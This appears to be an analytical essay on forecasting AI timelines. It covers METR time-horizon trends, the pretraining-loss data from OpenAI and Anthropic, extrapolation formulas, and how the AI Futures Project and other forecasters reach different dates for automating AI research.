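In late November OpenAI's data on pretraining seemed to show a much larger acceleration. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It tested each model before reinforcement learning, using the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these figures are in natural logarithms, the usual unit, the probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by 2% a year before February 2026 and by 17% a year afterwards. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s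 perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend make the recent fall between four and ten times as fast as before.

AI-driven research could explain such a break, but so could a backlog of delayed improvements. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On that reading, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied existing discoveries and then used computing power that was already available. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen code was small.

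Anthropic's data lend some support to the backlog explanation. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR thought Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been nearly flat beforehand, while Anthropic's had kept falling. If AI research assistants were the main cause at both companies, the two breaks would probably look more alike. However, the companies used different data, so the sizes of the changes aren't comparable.

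The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own capability index show no break corresponding to OpenAI's. In a December 5 research note, three METR researchers suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use extra output, the text they generate while working through a problem. Reinforcement learning can improve this skill greatly while barely changing pretraining loss, and the tests behind both indices allow long output. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly through better use of output before 2026 and mostly through better pretraining since, which would have left the overall pace about the same.

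METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If the hypothesis is right, the trend in horizons can look steady even when its cause has changed. The trend might then continue because developers keep finding new sources of improvement as old ones decline, but its past smoothness does not guarantee that they will find the next one in time. According to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through contributions from AI.

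### What each case predicts for 2027

The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours on November 20, 2026.

| Case | Doubling time | End of June 2027 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning was a one-time gain and nothing replaces it | 7 months | 80 hours | 150 hours |
| The recent pace continues | 3.6 months | 160 hours | 530 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 3.6 months, then falling | 180 hours | 860 hours |
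| AI research doubles the pace | 1.8 months | 670 hours | 7,000 hours |

By the end of 2027, the horizon would be just under a working month in the slowest case and three and a half working years in the fastest. The projected slowdown in compute growth doesn't affect these figures because it starts in 2028.

A horizon near 80 hours next June would not prove that growth had slowed, because a twofold error in the estimated task times could explain the gap between 80 and 160 hours. By December, the slow case and the recent pace will differ by a factor of 3.5, which will be easier to detect. The third row will be hard to distinguish from the second all year.

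METR could miss the fastest case, because no suite contains enough tasks that take years and nobody could time people doing them. Pretraining loss would then be a more useful measure. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly again in 2027, while Anthropic's should change little. If AI is driving the gains, the loss should keep falling quickly at both companies, even if their computing power grows no faster.

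## How forecasters reach different dates from the same data

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster needs four numbers: the horizon now (h), the horizon at which automation would follow (L), the factor by which horizons on real work are shorter than on METR's tasks (k), and the doubling time (d). The wait is then

T = d · log₂(k · L / h)

The doubling time multiplies the whole result, while the other three numbers only add or remove doublings.

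### A working year from a 40-hour start

Kinniment and colleagues put the best models' 50% horizon at about a working week, or 40 hours, in November 2026. If a forecaster expects automation when the horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 50-fold, which is 5.6 doublings. That takes 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and 39 months if it doubles every seven.

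A more sceptical forecaster might accept Naam's estimate, drawn from AI companies' records, that horizons on real research work are 33 times shorter, which adds five doublings. If horizons on real work also double only once a year, the total wait is nearly 11 years.

| Requirement | Doublings | 3.6 months each | 7 months each | 12 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working year on METR's tasks, 50% success | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 | July 2032 |
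| A working year on real work, 50% success | 10.7 | February 2030 | February 2033 | July 2037 |
| A working year on real work, 80% success | 13.0 | October 2030 | June 2034 | November 2039 |

The second row is somewhat too pessimistic because Naam's ratio compares horizons at 80% success, and the gap at 50% seems to be nearer 18-fold. The third row applies the ratio at 80% success, starting from a horizon of eight hours.

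At the recent pace, a 33-fold discount on task horizons delays the date they reach a working year only from mid-2028 to early 2030. Lengthening the doubling time to a year then adds another seven and a half years. For a larger discount to add the same seven and a half years at the recent pace, horizons on real work would have to be shorter by a further factor of about 30 million.

If a forecaster sets the required length very high, it matters more than the discount. Requiring 125 working years instead of one adds seven doublings, which take 25 months at the recent pace or seven years at one doubling a year. A forecaster may also think that no length is sufficient, because automation depends on something the tasks don't measure, such as knowing which questions are worth researching. The formula then gives only the date when AI reaches a certain task length on METR's chart, and puts no upper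 limit on the wait for automation.

Some forecasters disagree about the length of the wait without saying which of the four numbers they disagree about. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, helped write the timeline forecast for *AI 2027* but predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. A superhuman coder can do any programming task that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. In October 2025 the company still held to what it called the "Not-So-Fast Thesis". It cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the bottleneck for coding agents was "actually making it work".

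Tripling the 20-month wait in the example moves the date when task horizons reach a working year to December 2031. A forecaster could get that date by tripling the doubling time to about 11 months, or by keeping it at 3.6 months and dividing METR's horizons by 2,500. The first seems far more plausible, so anyone who expects a much longer wait probably also expects slower growth, or doubts that a working year is enough.

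### Why hour-long horizons did not automate ten-minute jobs

In May 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour, Ho asked why they had not automated the many tasks that take people ten minutes. Ho accepted that METR had found exponential improvement on the kinds of task found in software benchmarks, and thought the seven-month doubling time mattered more than the current horizon. But Ho rejected the inference that AI could do most things a person can do in an hour, because horizons differ between domains and real tasks need higher success rates and depend on context.

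Ho illustrates the importance of domain with Tamay Besiroglu's point that if someone had measured horizons on chess, AI systems of the early 1990s would have seemed able to do tasks lasting hours or days. Ho admits that this calculation rests on a speculative link between chess ratings and human time. Even so, a long horizon in chess would have been almost no guide to AI's ability at other work, although some researchers once thought that solving chess would be a large step towards AGI. METR's tasks are much closer to valuable work than chess is, but by some measures even all remote work makes up only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy.

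Ho's most fully developed reason is that models lack context. A language model can write a plausible email faster than any person, yet people still wrote their own. Ho went through emails received over the previous year and found that a model would typically have lacked some fact, such as what two people had said when they met, or would not have known the user's preferences. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but giving it the rest of the context might mean recording people's conversations all day, which would create security problems and change social norms.

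An obstacle of this kind fits badly into the formula above because it can't be expressed as a fixed number of doublings. A model with a one-year horizon would still not know what its user had said over lunch, and a company could build the missing infrastructure with the models it already has, without waiting for better ones.

The reliability argument is now weaker. Ho estimated that requiring a higher success rate shortened the one-hour horizon more than tenfold, but the 50% horizon has since grown about fortyfold. On METR's tasks, the extrapolated 99% horizon is now about 12 minutes. If people continue to do most ten-minute jobs themselves, domain and context must explain more of why they do.

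Ho said researchers should find out how much different tasks depend on context, how hard it is to give AI the relevant data, and how often people already use AI for tasks of one or ten minutes, but did not name a result that would settle the matter. Ho also thought these limits only partly explained why some researchers had longer timelines than the *AI 2027* forecasters. Ho attributed another large part of the difference to disagreement over how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow AI research.

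The disagreement that matters most for the date is whether benchmarks improve more slowly the more closely their scores track economic output. One reader of the essay expected that they would. Kwa predicted that benchmarks that track output closely would be harder by a constant factor but would improve at similar rates. In the formula, the reader was proposing a larger d and Kwa a larger k. Kwa also said that early data showed rates of improvement varying significantly between domains, so the prediction of similar rates applies to economically valuable work, not to every domain.

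### Open-ended research and slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, hold a view often taken for scepticism about AI. In November 2026 they called advanced AI a transformative technology, expected its capabilities to continue improving quickly, and took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they argue that most tests of that prospect use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones.

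Their evidence comes from an experiment that Kapoor, Narayanan and others published in July. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes it. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

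The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They mostly responded to faults raised in their own AI-written reviews by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

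Two rejections are weak evidence of a chasm, because METR's curve predicts them without any special penalty for open-ended work. If a paper took its authors 500 hours, it was five doublings beyond 16 hours, which was roughly the horizon of the best measured models that summer. On a curve of average slope, a model would succeed at about 5% of such tasks. The logs are more informative than the verdicts. An agent that abandons a good idea because of bad data shows poor judgment, and more time would not have helped agents that left their budgets unspent.

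The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges both problems and the team's known position in the debate. Better agent software might also fix some of the failures, such as ignoring a limit on the paper's length. The team plans to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models, and the results could change its mind. If experts' opinions of agents' papers improved as quickly as agents' scores on verifiable tasks, there would be no growing chasm between the two.

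#### When the slowest step sets the pace

The same essay argues that even if agents overcome these weaknesses, AI research may have other steps that they cannot speed up. It bases this on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share s of the work 100 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes 1/(1 − s + s/100) times as fast. That is about twice as fast if AI speeds up half of the work, and only about 17 times as fast if it speeds up 95%.

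METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed cannot show which steps will remain slow. A twofold speed-up could be close to the limit if AI cannot accelerate half of the work, or it could be an early point on the way to a 17-fold speed-up. METR looked for bottlenecks and foresaw none that would stop further acceleration, but some appear only after further progress. For example, few people recognised how much high-quality training environments for reinforcement learning would matter until developers needed them. The newsletter also does not settle whether open-ended research limits the pace of progress at all, since AI might advance a long way through improvements that a program can check.

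Kapoor and colleagues also expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's economic effects more than capability does. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of safety risks and regulation. They ask whether simulation or regulatory reform could shorten the trials.

Automation may lag behind a sufficient task horizon, and data on software purchases show what such a lag might look like. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ask whether organisations have begun to use coding agents to build software they used to buy. They take METR's horizon to have doubled every 129 days since 2023, yet purchased software's share of US investment rose over the period they examined. In a McKinsey survey, however, 32% of respondents said their organisation had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build the functions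 with agents.

Malo and colleagues explain how both can be true. A company that builds its own tool pays to write it, verify it, move its data across, maintain it and cover the cost of failures. A longer horizon mainly lowers the cost of writing it. Building becomes worthwhile when the total cost, adjusted for things like convenience and trust, falls below the price of buying. Spending could therefore hold steady for a long time and then change quickly. Monthly questions on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, have fallen 99.1% from their 2022 level, although the decline began years before ChatGPT.

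Two forecasters can accept the same task horizon and growth rate and still give dates years apart if one is forecasting automated AI research and the other a transformed economy. One reason is that an AI company needs permission from fewer outsiders to change how it works than a hospital does.

### How one parameter moves a forecast by 22 years

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes the best-known forecasts with short timelines. Its AI Futures Model originally used METR's horizons to help forecast when there would be an Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The horizons were used to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need, and other parts of the model were used to estimate when developers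 would have that much.

The forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is as hard as the last, which the model represents with a parameter called the "doubling difficulty growth factor". If the factor is 1, every doubling takes the same increase in effective compute. If it is below 1, each doubling takes a smaller increase than the last, and the horizon grows faster than exponentially. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa pointed out that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to set it.

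The effect is easy to reproduce in a simplified form. Let the next doubling take D months and each later one take g times as long as the one before. The time for N doublings is then

T = D · (1 − g^N) / (1 − g)

and simply D · N when g is 1. The table applies this to the 13 doublings in the strictest case above, with a first doubling of 3.6 months. It assumes that effective compute grows at a steady rate, which the full model does not.

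| Growth factor g | Each doubling compared with the last | Date of the 13th doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% shorter | April 2028 |
| 0.9 | 10% shorter | February 2029 |
| 1 | The same | October 2030 |
| 1.1 | 10% longer | March 2034 |
| 1.2 | 20% longer | June 2041 |

The dates in the first and last rows are 13 years apart, but the two rows differ by at most six weeks on when the next two doublings finish, which is too little for METR to tell them apart. Forecasters therefore have to choose g largely by argument. The main argument for a value below 1 is that a fully capable AI would have an infinite horizon, but that doesn't establish when doublings start to get easier.

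One of the model's creators broadly agreed with Kwa and added that the date could move even further, since the model also allows doublings to get harder. With a pure exponential and this creator's other settings, the model gave a date of 2035 for an Automated Coder. The creator put little weight on that date because people also disagree about how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need.

A forecaster can at least commit in advance to what fast growth would look like. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had thought there were reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found that GPT-5's horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, almost two doublings short of that. He estimated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and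 210 historically, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but without very large jumps.

The task horizon measured by METR passed eight hours in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6. The fast scenario was wrong about the date by only six months. When the doubling time is this short, a forecast of rapid growth can fail by a matter of months.

### Measuring speed-up instead of task length

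By August 2026 the AI Futures forecasters were looking for something better to extrapolate than task horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that anchoring their model to horizons has "huge weaknesses". They write that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponential the growth should be. These are two of the main objections to horizon forecasts, raised by forecasters who themselves have short timelines.

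Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the wait is

T = D · log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

where U is the uplift now, U* is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and D is the doubling time of uplift minus one. Daniel Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. That is 4.2 doublings, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

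The required uplift is easier to estimate than a required horizon, but the present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's second trial with programmers, as something like a lower bound. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, the average answer was 4. With the other values unchanged, raising the present uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the forecast from April 2030 to September 2027.

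Anthropic's surveys also supply much of the evidence for growth. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months, or every three and a half after correcting for an unusually strong model. Staff may well exaggerate their uplift. Lifland and colleagues reply that this bias would not affect the growth rate unless the bias had been increasing. That is fair, but even a constant bias would make the estimate of present uplift too high and the forecast date too early.

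#### METR's simplified model

In February 2026 a METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which METR describes as a model of the time until near-full automation of AI research and development. Kwa had outlined such a model a few weeks earlier. The published model directly tracks how much AI speeds up research labour. If AI does a share f of the work, people do only 1 − f of it, so their labour goes 1/(1 − f) times as far. This multiple, the uplift, is 2 when AI does half of the work. When AI does 95%, the uplift is 20, which is Kokotajlo's figure for an Automated Coder.

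The two approaches are closely related. If uplift is 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share, then uplift minus one is f/(1 − f), the odds of automation. Assuming that these odds double at a steady rate is the same as assuming that the log-odds rise linearly. The share then follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first and again near 100%.

With this approach, forecasters don't have to say what horizon would be long enough, but they do have to estimate what share of work AI does now and how quickly that share rises with capability. Kwa suggested estimating the present share from transcripts of real coding sessions, uplift trials or the opinions of staff at AI companies. One option for estimating the rate of increase was to use time horizons, corrected for the difference between benchmarks and real work. Forecasters who disagree about METR's horizons would then disagree about the correction.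 Repeated uplift trials would avoid that dispute, and their results would also change such a forecast most clearly.

#### Three forecasters with one model

Lifland and colleagues found that anchoring the model to horizons, uplift or company revenue gave quite similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three separate forecasts would be, because all three anchors feed into the same model of how effective compute grows. The forecasters then each weighted the methods and gave these dates for the Automated Coder, assuming companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

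| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasters think the Automated Coder could come very soon, and their early dates are within five months of one another. Their late dates span 40 years. They differ mostly in how likely they think it is that the Automated Coder will take decades, and current measurements provide little evidence about that. A median doesn't show this difference. Lifland's median is January 2030, but his forecast also gives a one-in-ten chance that it will arrive after 2070.

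The medians have also moved quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months after the model came out, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August the group judged that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

### The November revisions

On November 10, the day Kapoor and colleagues published their essay, the AI Futures forecasters announced much shorter timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar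 work will arrive before 2028.

The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the twofold acceleration there, which the forecasters convert to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The forecasters then estimated the date in several ways.

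| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the shares of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

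None of these methods extends METR's time horizons, so an objection to the horizon trend does little to weaken the group's latest dates directly. But most of the methods rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so their agreement does not amount to five independent confirmations. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3, and 80% of that, calculated in the same way, is a speed-up from AI of only 1.2. Requiring the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May already pushed its date later than February, because it implied slower growth. A lower revised estimate for November would make the date later still.

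This forecast disagrees most directly with Kapoor and colleagues about research taste, the judgment about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. In the median model run that fits METR's estimate, AI's research taste in September 2026 already equals that of a median researcher. Agents with that much taste should not have dropped their best ideas on the basis of poor data, as the agents in the July experiment did. But those agents were older and the experiment involved only two papers, so the result doesn't refute the model. Repeating the experiment with the models of late 2026 would test the disagreement better than another doubling of the horizon would.

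Two days later, *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) took a position between these. It separates the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. METR's findings moved Davidson strongly towards the first claim, because AI was both better at research and improving faster than Davidson had realised, but only moderately towards the second.

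Davidson splits the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. On the first step, the evidence that a moderate gain in capability brings a lot of extra labour was much stronger than Davidson had expected. On the second, a twofold speed-up without a matching acceleration in computing power rules out the view that compute already limits everything. It doesn't rule out compute becoming a limit later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so researchers could not discover or use them without more training compute. The third step looked slightly stronger than before.

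These steps correspond to the three factors in Whitfill and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration, θ, α and λ/β, whose product has to exceed 1. With θ at 1, the values they cited for OpenAI gave a product of 0.64. Raising θ to 1.5, α to 0.7 and λ/β to 1 gives 1.05. A large revision to θ and small ones to the other two are enough to meet the condition, but the uncertainty in each factor is larger than the 0.05 margin. Davidson likewise thinks an explosion may or may not happen, and is less confident of one than the AI Futures forecasters seem to be. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.
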